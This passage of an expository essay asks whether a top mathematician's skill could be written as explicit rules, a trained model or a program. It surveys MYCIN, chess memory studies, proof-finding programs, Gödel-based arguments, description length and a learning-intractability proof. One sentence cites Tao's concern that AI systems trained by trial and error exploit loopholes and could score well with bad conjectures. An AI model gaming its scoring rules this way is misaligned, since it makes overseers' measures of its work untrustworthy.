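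Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They collected prescriptions for ten meningitis cases from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several others. Eight outside specialists then judged the prescriptions without knowing that any came from a computer. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, and each Stanford specialist's between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two judgements out of 80, too small to show that it was better, but it clearly matched the specialists on these cases. The low scores also show that specialists often reject each other's choices, so the rules had no agreed set of right answers to reproduce.

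MYCIN's builders retired its knowledge base on infections in 1978 without ever trying it on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, describes several practical obstacles, none of which implies that the rules were bad. The program asked 50 or 60 questions per case, and few doctors wanted to type that many answers when they could phone a specialist. Doctors also couldn't volunteer an important fact before the program asked for it.

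But collecting the rules was slow. An expert suggested a rule, and a programmer entered it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. The expert then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the cycle started again. The builders had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide how much certainty to give a new one. The final chapter calls acquiring knowledge this way "the critical bottleneck" in building expert systems.

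Experts also left out facts that seemed too obvious to mention. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. Although the rules were enough for a computer to match a specialist's prescriptions, they were not enough to train a specialist, and students learned less from them than the builders expected. A rule might go straight from an observation to a diagnosis and skip the physiology that connects them, which made the rules hard to remember.

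Rules can also go out of date. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure its computers. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. XCON performed well enough, but it became so hard to modify that the company developed a new programming language for its successor.

### Stored patterns in chess

William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 study of chess players suggests why some skills would need even more rules than this. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were in random places, the master did no better than the others.

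Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters don't simply have better memories, but recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as a single item. Simon's estimates of how many patterns a master knows ranged from about 10,000 to 100,000. If each pattern also suggests a move, the master's skill might amount to a very long list of rules of the form "if you see this, consider that". In that case, teaching someone a few hundred maxims would convey very little of the skill.

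However, the study included only one master, and it measured memory rather than playing skill. In 1990 Anders Ericsson and Mary Harris reported that they had trained someone who didn't play chess to recall real positions about as well as a master, in roughly 50 hours. Besides knowing the patterns, a player therefore has to know what they are good for and calculate what happens next.

A computer can play chess at the highest level without storing what a master stores. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by combining hand-written rules for evaluating positions with a search of about 200 million positions a second. It showed that a program could play championship chess, but it did not provide an explicit rule for doing so, because nobody could follow the program's instructions by hand. Later programs learned to evaluate positions for themselves.

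### Which skills yield to rules

The skills that were easiest to write down as rules depended on a few cues that someone could point to or measure, and had a small, fixed set of answers. Chick sexers got quick feedback, because experts checked trainees' work and sexers could settle disagreements by cutting the bird open. This helped them learn, and the same kind of feedback lets a researcher test whether a rule works. Chess has fixed outcomes, but it has too many relevant patterns to list, and a player can't tell from a loss alone which move was the mistake.

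*Major Lessons from This Work* gives similar conditions for systems like MYCIN. The possible answers should come from a list made in advance, and a reasonably small vocabulary should describe any case. The data should mostly arrive at once, and an expert should need some time to solve the problem but not dozens of hours. Mathematical research meets almost none of these conditions. Mathematicians invent new strategies and definitions as they go, a problem can take months, and a failed attempt may not reveal which early choice was wrong.

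This evidence is somewhat selective because researchers prefer to study skills they can score, and rules for those skills are also easier to write. Less is known about skills without clear right answers, some of which might follow simple rules that nobody has looked for.

### Rules for finding proofs

The best-known attempt to write down how to solve mathematical problems is George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945). Pólya advises readers to ask, for example, whether they know a related problem or could solve a special case first. Many mathematicians recognise their own habits in this advice, but students who learn it don't automatically get better at solving problems.

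Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who became an education researcher, explained why. "Try a special case" is a label for many different procedures. If a problem asks about every whole number n, a student might work out the answer for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and look for a pattern. If it is about the roots of polynomials, the student might choose polynomials that are easy to factor. A student who can tell which procedure to use already has much of the skill. Schoenfeld had more success when he taught the narrower procedures separately and trained students to keep asking whether their current approach was getting anywhere. So Pólya's advice can be made more explicit, but the list of procedures gets much longer.

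Douglas Lenat's program AM, written at Stanford in the mid-1970s, used rules for a different part of research, choosing what to study. Lenat gave it about 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. One rule was to look at extreme cases of anything interesting. After AM arrived at the idea of divisors, it looked at numbers with very few of them and so found the primes. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, which is true and important. AM couldn't prove anything, and after these early finds it produced little of interest.

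In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's descriptions of AM with what was known of its code. They argued that the rules in the program were less clear and general than the published versions, which made it hard to tell what had produced the discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered another explanation for the discoveries the same year. AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp suits this kind of mathematics so well that small changes to a program often gave another meaningful concept, so part of AM's apparent taste may have come from the language. Once concepts needed longer programs, small changes mostly gave nonsense.

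Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers aimed for something narrower, a program that would prove routine theorems the way a person would. Their prover, which they first described in 2013, had a list of moves ranked by priority, such as replacing a term with its definition or applying a known result to the current goal. At each step it made the first possible move on the list. It avoided the huge searches that other provers relied on, and it wrote up its proofs in ordinary English. It could show, for example, that the overlap of two open sets is open, a standard undergraduate exercise.

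Gowers tested the write-ups on readers of his blog. For each of five problems he posted three proofs, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student. He first asked readers how well the proofs were written, then told them that one was by a computer and asked which. Typically about half of the votes were correct, compared with the third expected from guessing. The program could therefore pass for a student fairly often, but this was a test of its writing. A well-taught student knows what to try at each step of these problems, so they provide little evidence about how mathematicians choose a strategy when nobody knows what will work.

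In 2022 Gowers announced a larger project to extend this approach. He reasoned that people must have some way of narrowing the search for a proof, since there are far too many possible arguments to check, and he hoped to identify it and program it. The Asterisk essay describes the project as a bet against applying huge amounts of computing power to deep learning. In 2025 Gowers reported that the project had supported several PhD students and postdocs, and announced a public database of "structured motivated proofs", in which contributors would explain where each step came from. The database is a way to collect data, not a finished prover, and people could use the data to train models as well as to find rules.

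By May 2026 Gowers was writing about a trained model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. *Some Notes on AI*, a post by the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, links to Gowers's account. According to a reader's comment on Woit's post, the model had built on an undergraduate's research project, and specialists considered the results good enough for part of a PhD thesis. This makes hand-written rules look like a slow way to get new theorems. It doesn't settle whether Gowers is right that people find proofs by methods they could write down, because it doesn't explain how people find them.

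### A language for plausibility

Tao has suggested writing down a different part of the skill, the judgment that a conjecture is plausible or that a strategy looks promising. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs because logicians had worked out exactly what a proof is by the early 20th century. No comparable language exists for stating these judgments. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tao said he would like a semi-formal one, but called it "more of a wish than a plan".

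One of his examples is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians are convinced it is true, though no one has proved it, because primes behave in many ways like random numbers. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If primes were random, the chance that n and n + 2 were both prime would be about 1/(ln n)², or one in 190 near a million. These chances shrink so slowly that their sum over all n grows without limit, so twin primes should never run out.

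But the same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Mathematicians know to correct the random model for this. A language for plausibility would have to include such corrections, and also provide a way to detect when a model needs one that nobody has thought of yet.

Evidence from data is just as hard to weigh. Kepler based his third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, on only six planets, and it was correct. Johann Bode promoted a formula for the planets' distances that rested on about as much data. Astronomers then found Uranus and the asteroid Ceres where the formula predicted, but not Neptune, and Tao regards the earlier matches as a fluke. A rule to trust any simple formula after two successful predictions would have led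 astronomers to accept Bode's.

Tao also wants the language to be hard to cheat. AI systems trained by trial and error are very good at finding loopholes, so if the rules for plausibility had any, a system could learn to score well with bad conjectures. There are also few examples to base the rules on. Tao estimated that the history of science offers perhaps a hundred stories of major turning points, all from one civilisation. He suggested that researchers might learn more by giving small AIs very simple problems, such as arithmetic, and studying the strategies they develop.

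## Whether Gödel's theorem puts mathematical insight beyond any program

In the early 20th century, many logicians hoped that one set of axioms and rules could prove every truth about whole numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no such set can. Some people have concluded that mathematicians can see truths that no program can reach. If they are right, an explicit rule, a trained model and a brain emulation would all fall short of Tao, because all three are programs.

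### The theorem

A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference, specified so that a computer can check any claimed proof. The standard example for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers. For a system F, the proof runs as follows:

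1. Give every formula and every proof in F its own number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with numbers, which F can carry out.
2. Take the template "F cannot prove the sentence you get by putting the number of template x into template x". This template has a number too. Put that number in place of x, and you get a sentence stating that F cannot prove that very sentence. Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F).
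3. Suppose F proves G(F). The proof has a number, and F can confirm by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G(F). So F also proves that G(F) is provable, which is the negation of G(F), and F is inconsistent.
4. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). That is exactly what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

Adding G(F) to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

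This reasoning can be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which it can't do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most of the dispute about minds depends on it.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

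The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It relies on the fact that every program for producing theorems has a matching formal system, whose axioms are the program's starting assumptions and whose rules are its operations. Applied to Tao, the argument is:

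1. Suppose the statements about whole numbers that Tao could prove are exactly those that some consistent formal system F proves.
2. Tao can see that G(F) is true.
3. F cannot prove G(F).
4. So Tao can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
5. The same reasoning works for any F, so Tao is not equivalent to any program.

Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who beats one machine this way has not beaten all machines, since another machine could prove the first one's Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that he needed to beat only one machine at a time. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name one that can do everything a mind can, and Lucas would then find a sentence that this machine can't prove. Instructing the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences to its axioms doesn't help, because the instruction is finite and so the improved machine still has a Gödel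 sentence.

The argument is still discussed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea that a computer could be conscious, lists it among those claiming that minds can do things no digital computer can.

### Whether Tao could see that the sentence is true

Gödel proved that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but F can prove this conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967), Benacerraf imagines a machine named Maud that works through Gödel's proof about itself and reaches the same conditional conclusion as Lucas. Lucas can get further than Maud only if he knows that Maud is consistent.

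Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and can therefore accept its Gödel sentence. But F is supposed to match everything Tao could ever prove, and Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F might be as complicated as a whole brain. Logicians could still rewrite it as axioms and rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as the brain process it came from, and nobody could tell by inspection that it was valid.

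Aaronson adds in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that the argument treats people and computers differently. If a person may assume that F is consistent, a computer should be allowed to as well, and then the computer can also prove G(F).

Lucas thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency. He argued that people drop a contradiction when they notice it, and that thinking would be impossible if they couldn't assume they were basically consistent. He admitted that early set theory had seemed like common sense but turned out to be inconsistent. Even if Lucas's reasons are good, they support Tao's trust in his own consistency, and they extend to F only if he knows that F is equivalent to him.

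*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of only one particular sentence, and that consistency can be proved without it. Peano arithmetic can describe a procedure that takes any derivation and supplies a proof that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, and it can prove that the procedure works. The paper concludes that logic does not stop a machine from verifying its own reasoning. The machine can therefore verify more than Lucas supposed, but it still can't prove G(F). To get from "there is a proof that each derivation is free of contradiction" to "each derivation is free of contradiction", the machine would have to assume that what it proves is true, and whether it can justify that assumption is the original problem.

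### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system would produce any statement, whereas people treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them. He thought a machine that corrected its mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

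Turing had already considered fallible machines in his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. He added that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility.

Suppose a program handles only statements of the form "this computation never stops". It accepts all of them at first, runs all the computations in parallel, and withdraws a statement if its computation stops. The program makes many mistakes, but it eventually corrects each of them, and it never withdraws a true statement. G(F) is equivalent to a statement of this form, namely that a search for a proof of G(F) in F never succeeds. So the program accepts the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and never withdraws it, while no consistent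 formal system can prove all of these sentences.

The program has no insight, and it can never mark an answer as final. Lucas could also defeat it with a different kind of sentence, about which statements it will keep in the end. But it shows that a machine that can revise its answers can end up right about all the sentences that were supposed to separate people from machines.

Replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) accepted that individual mathematicians often make errors. He argued that no program can match the ideal of what people can prove in principle, once they have corrected their mistakes. Even if he is right, the mathematicians trying to reach that ideal might still be equivalent to programs. Penrose conceded that this might not seem unreasonable, but asked how programs could recognise a standard that no program can meet. One possible answer is that they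 recognise it imperfectly, as people do.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) derives new limits on AI from Gödel's methods, but it does not try to show that people can do something no AI can. It calls the argument of Lucas and Penrose "quite contested" and notes a core objection, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

### Penrose's later argument

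In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to do without the claim that Tao could examine F and see that it was consistent. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. The argument can be put like this:

1. Tao supposes that he is F, meaning that F contains every method of proof open to people.
2. He trusts those methods, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
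3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But Tao has just worked out G(F′) from the supposition that he is F, using methods open to people. F′ contains both the supposition and the methods, so F′ should be able to prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so Tao is not F.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier one, because Tao no longer has to study F and only has to know that his own methods are sound. But Chalmers, building on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, showed that assuming Tao knows this leads to a contradiction by itself.

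Suppose Tao is certain that he never believes a contradiction, and that he can tell what he believes and what follows from it. Gödel's method gives a sentence S equivalent to "Tao does not believe S". If Tao believed S, he would believe that he didn't believe it. He would also know that he did believe it, so he would believe a contradiction. Tao is certain that he never does that, so he concludes that he doesn't believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so he now believes S and has contradicted himself.

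This reasoning doesn't assume that Tao is equivalent to a program. A mind that worked by some unknown, uncomputable physics would run into the same contradiction, so Penrose's contradiction doesn't refute the supposition that Tao is F. Chalmers concluded that people may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

Penrose replied that Tao needs to be certain of his soundness only for statements that a particular computation never stops. S is not a statement of that kind, so the contradiction disappears. A limited form of self-trust can therefore be consistent, but Penrose's argument may not work with that limit, because it also uses the statement "I am F", which is not about whether a computation stops. In 2018 the philosopher Peter Koellner examined the argument using a formal theory of truth and provability, and found that it cannot be carried out in that theory.

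### A program that cannot identify itself

Benacerraf drew a different conclusion from Gödel's theorem, and it bears directly on whether anyone could find a program for Tao's ability. Let W be a program that produces theorems. Benacerraf showed that these three claims can't all be true, provided Tao proves only truths and can prove that he does:

- Tao can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- Tao can prove that everything W proves is something he can prove too.
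- W can prove everything that Tao can.

If Tao can prove that W's theorems are all among his own, he can prove that W is consistent, because he trusts his own proofs. If he can also prove that W includes arithmetic, he can express W's consistency as a statement about numbers. Since W can prove everything that Tao can, it can prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

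Lucas would conclude that Tao can prove things W can't, but it is equally possible that W matches Tao perfectly and that he can't prove the facts about W that the argument needs. Tao needs W's code to write down its Gödel sentence, and seeing only its output isn't enough. Even if he had the right program's code, he might be unable to prove that it was the right one. Benacerraf wrote that if he is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), he may be unable to find out which one.

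Later logicians made this precise. William Reinhardt showed, within a formal theory of knowledge about arithmetic, that a knower can't know that a particular program produces exactly what the knower knows. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that the knower can, without contradiction, know that some such program exists. Benacerraf had been less confident. In an appendix he derived a contradiction from principles much like the ones he had used, and he left the problem for another paper.

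In the rejoinder *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) described his argument as a way of refuting any particular machine that someone proposes, not as a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine. Because the argument requires an opponent to propose a specific machine first, it has little force against someone who claims only that some unspecified program is equivalent to Tao.

Penrose admitted that a sound but unrecognisable program for mathematical understanding was logically possible. He thought it very unlikely, because natural selection could hardly have given our ancestors a program for advanced mathematics, which they had no use for. But evolution could have supplied a general ability to learn, as it must have done for chess. Penrose also argued that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it and could apply Gödel's theorem to those.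 But knowing how someone trained a system doesn't prove that the system is sound. In comments on his blog post *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 10.5*, Aaronson noted that researchers study neural networks by experiment because they can prove so little about them. Trained models now find proofs of new theorems, although their makers have no proof that the models reason soundly.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from making an accurate emulation of Tao or having good reason to think it is accurate. A scan of Tao's brain could give him the code that he supposedly can't identify, but Chalmers argues that this doesn't bring the paradox back, because a scan is outside evidence. Tao might become confident that the emulation was equivalent to him and that he was reliable, and so believe its Gödel sentence, but he would be relying on empirical evidence rather than a mathematical proof.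 The emulation could reach the same belief if someone showed it the same evidence.

### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Feferman's *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems. Diophantine problems are questions about whether equations have whole-number solutions, and one is absolutely unsolvable if no proof a person could ever devise would answer it.

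If everything people could prove matches some consistent system F, then nobody could ever prove its Gödel sentence G(F), which can be turned into a diophantine problem. If people could solve every diophantine problem, there is no such F. Gödel's theorem doesn't determine which is the case. Feferman also quotes the logician George Boolos, who warned that it isn't obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine.

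Absolutely unsolvable problems are hard to find, because a problem that one set of axioms can't settle may be solvable with another. *How Much Math Is Knowable?* (Aaronson, 2025) describes a good candidate. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the most steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before stopping, among those that stop when started on a blank tape. An international collaboration proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. BB(549) is also a definite whole number, but the standard axioms of set theory can't settle its value. Stronger axioms could, but Gödel's theorem doesn't establish whether mathematicians would ever have good enough reason to adopt them.

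### One mathematician with a finite life

Lucas's argument is about what a mathematician could prove with unlimited time and memory. Tao will prove only a finite number of theorems, and a program could store them all. So no record of Tao's actual work could show that it was beyond every program.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin put a version of this point to Penrose, who replied that it would undermine all science, since a big enough table could reproduce any finite set of observations. Penrose added that whoever filled in the table would need mathematical understanding to get the answers right. Both points are fair, but neither shows that this understanding is uncomputable. As Aaronson argues, if a table doesn't count because it is too big, the dispute is about how small a program could be rather than whether one exists.

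Tao's finite lifespan also weakens the claim that he could see that G(F) is true. If F's code had a trillion symbols and he read one every second without a break, he would need more than 31,000 years to finish it. In *Post-Human Mathematics*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2013) repeats Gödel's observation that a theorem that takes one line to state may have an extremely long proof. Even a theorem that is provable in F can therefore have a proof too long for a person or a computer to complete.

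Lucas's argument, even if correct, is compatible with an artificial mathematician that chooses problems and proves theorems as well as Tao does. Lucas accepted that engineers might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, though not every piece at once. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex artificial system might answer Gödel questions correctly, in which case he would call it a mind and not a machine.

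The logician Feferman thought it extremely implausible that a computer could model the mind, but he found that Penrose's argument did nothing to support this view. Mathematicians, he wrote, don't search mechanically through proofs until one ends in the right statement. They rely on heuristics, insight and experience, and then check the result. Tao stands out from other mathematicians because he is better at finding proofs, and Gödel's theorem is about which statements have proofs in a system, not how anyone finds them.

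## How long a description of a skill must be, and how hard it is to find

A table of questions and answers is the simplest formal description of what a person would do. Like the table of ways to split a problem, a complete table of Tao's answers to questions of a given length exists, though nobody has it. A useful description must also be short enough to store, quick enough to run, and possible to find.

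### The size of the table

Suppose Tao answers typed questions of 1,000 characters, about half a page, using 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks). Each character can be any of the 30, so there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ possible questions, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom stored the answers to a trillion trillion questions, there would be room for only 10¹⁰⁴ answers.

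Most of these questions are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. Programmers write out the conversations, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and types its next line. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

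This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer had thought of every clever reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He suggested ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but accepted that they only delay the point at which it becomes too large to build. His argument needs the machine only to be logically possible, but reproducing Tao's skill would require one that can be built.

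Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) develops the reply to Penrose that the real dispute is about how small a program could be. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass the Turing test has to claim, for example, that every successful program grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table does, because each extra character multiplies the number of entries by 30. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it. Mathematicians still can't prove even that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. Language models that fit on a few machines can now keep up a conversation for an hour, so at least ordinary conversation can be described far more briefly than by the table.

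A program's size may also matter to whether it understands anything. A program much smaller than the table can't store an answer to every question, so it has to work answers out. Some critics who reject the idea that a program could converse without understanding have argued that a compact program would need abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning, much as a mind does. Aaronson found this interesting but was reluctant to conclude that a small program would be conscious if a table with the same answers would not.

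### The shortest program

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, about as many as three decimal digits can, as Gregory Chaitin explains in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*. Chaitin was one of the people who devised Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of how short a description can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops.

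The first million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a million strings of that length has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

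No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a program C can do it, and that C is a million bits long.
2. Write a new program that goes through all strings in order of length, uses C to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits.
3. Such a string exists, because there are only finitely many programs of a billion bits or fewer and infinitely many strings.
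4. The new program consists of C and a few extra lines, so it is much shorter than a billion bits.
5. It therefore prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

Running every shorter program won't always reveal whether one of them prints the string, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them all. People can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but they usually can't tell when they have found the shortest. So, as Turing argued about laws of behaviour, failing to find a short program for Tao's choices would not show that none exists.

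A short program can also be useless, like the one for perfect chess. A program could try every string of up to 1,000 characters as a proof of some theorem and check each with a proof assistant. Apart from the proof assistant, it would need only a few lines of code, and it would find any proof of that length. But it would be too slow to run, because it might have to check 10¹⁴⁷⁷ candidates, the same number that made the table too big to store. Aaronson gives a similar example. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" describes exactly one number, and a short program is certain to find it eventually, but few people would say that this made the larger prime known.

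### Three sizes for a person

Nobody can calculate the shortest description of Tao, but there are rough figures for how much information goes into a person. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a champion who memorises one in 5.5 seconds, before solving it blindfolded, takes in about 12 bits a second. The paper's figures for other tasks range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a typical order of magnitude. The rate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that it counts which key a typist presses but not how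 hard.

At that rate, 50 years of 16-hour days produce about 10¹⁰ bits of behaviour. The other two figures are for the genome and the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons.

| What the description covers | Calculation | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | 3 billion bases × 2 bits | 6 × 10⁹ |
| 50 years of behaviour | 10 bits × 57,600 seconds a day × 18,250 days | about 10¹⁰ |
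| Synapse strengths | 10¹⁴ synapses × 5 bits | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The genome and the behaviour would each fit on an ordinary memory stick, while the synapses would need more than 50 terabytes. But the three figures describe different things. The genome helps to build a brain and contains nothing that Tao learned. It isn't a complete program either, because it needs a living cell to read it. The synapse figure is an upper limit, because it counts every combination of synapse strengths separately, even though many may produce the same behaviour.

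Zheng and Meister think the true figure for a brain is far lower. They argue that everything the brain stores came from the genes or through the senses. Someone who took in information at the rate of a memory champion for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Adding the genome brings the total to around 5 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold.

This depends on whether people also learn a lot unconsciously, which the 10-bit rate might miss. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself. The edges the kittens saw covered a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. So extensive rewiring can reflect very little information. However, a mathematician's feel for arguments,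 built up over thousands of examples, may be much more complex than a range of angles.

Eliashberg, in *Concept of E-machine*, proposed a very different split. He thought a description of an untrained brain could fit on a floppy disk, but that after ten years of learning it might take terabytes, because the brain keeps its experience in a fairly raw form. Nobody has measured how much a brain retains, so either estimate could be badly wrong. Still, both suggest that describing a system that can learn would take less information than describing everything it has learned.

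### Why a record is not a rule

Even a perfect record of Tao's behaviour would leave almost all of the table blank. If he had answered a new 1,000-character question every waking minute for 50 years, he would have answered about 17.5 million of the 10¹⁴⁷⁷ questions in the table. The record of those answers would not determine how he would answer the next question.

As with Wittgenstein's pupil, any finite record fits infinitely many rules, and the most obvious one can be wrong. Suppose someone marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a line, and counts the regions inside. The maximum number of regions for one to five points is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling fits this record, but the maximum for six points is 31. Adding that result rules out doubling, but infinitely many other rules still fit.

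The shortest program that prints the record doesn't solve the problem either. It only has to reproduce the past, and it might be short mainly because it exploits Tao's favourite phrases, which have little to do with how he chooses a proof strategy. Short rules that fit a lot of data often predict new cases well because they capture regularities in the world, but we would have to study Tao's choices to learn whether they contain such regularities.

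### A proof that learning is intractable

Even if a description of a skill exists, someone has to find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) said they had proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. Even when n is only 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

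They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Formally:

- A situation s is a string of at most n bits. B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones a human might show in situation s.
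- D is a probability distribution over pairs of situations and behaviours, from which Ingenia can draw examples.
- K is the length of the longest program she can store.
- She has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that the probability that A(s) is in Bₛ is at least |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).
- Her method has to succeed with a probability of at least δ(n).

|Bₛ|/|B| is the score that random guessing would get. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing is right 1% of the time, and a program that is right 1.1% of the time might be good enough. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

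The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The argument then goes:

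1. Suppose a tractable method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and run M on the examples.
3. Test the program that M finds on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best one will very probably beat a coin toss by a noticeable margin. If no program can, it won't.
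5. So M gives a tractable way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is believed to be none, M doesn't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They applied this to abilities such as reasoning and problem solving as well as to whole minds, so if they are right, it covers much of what Tao does.

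### What the proof leaves out

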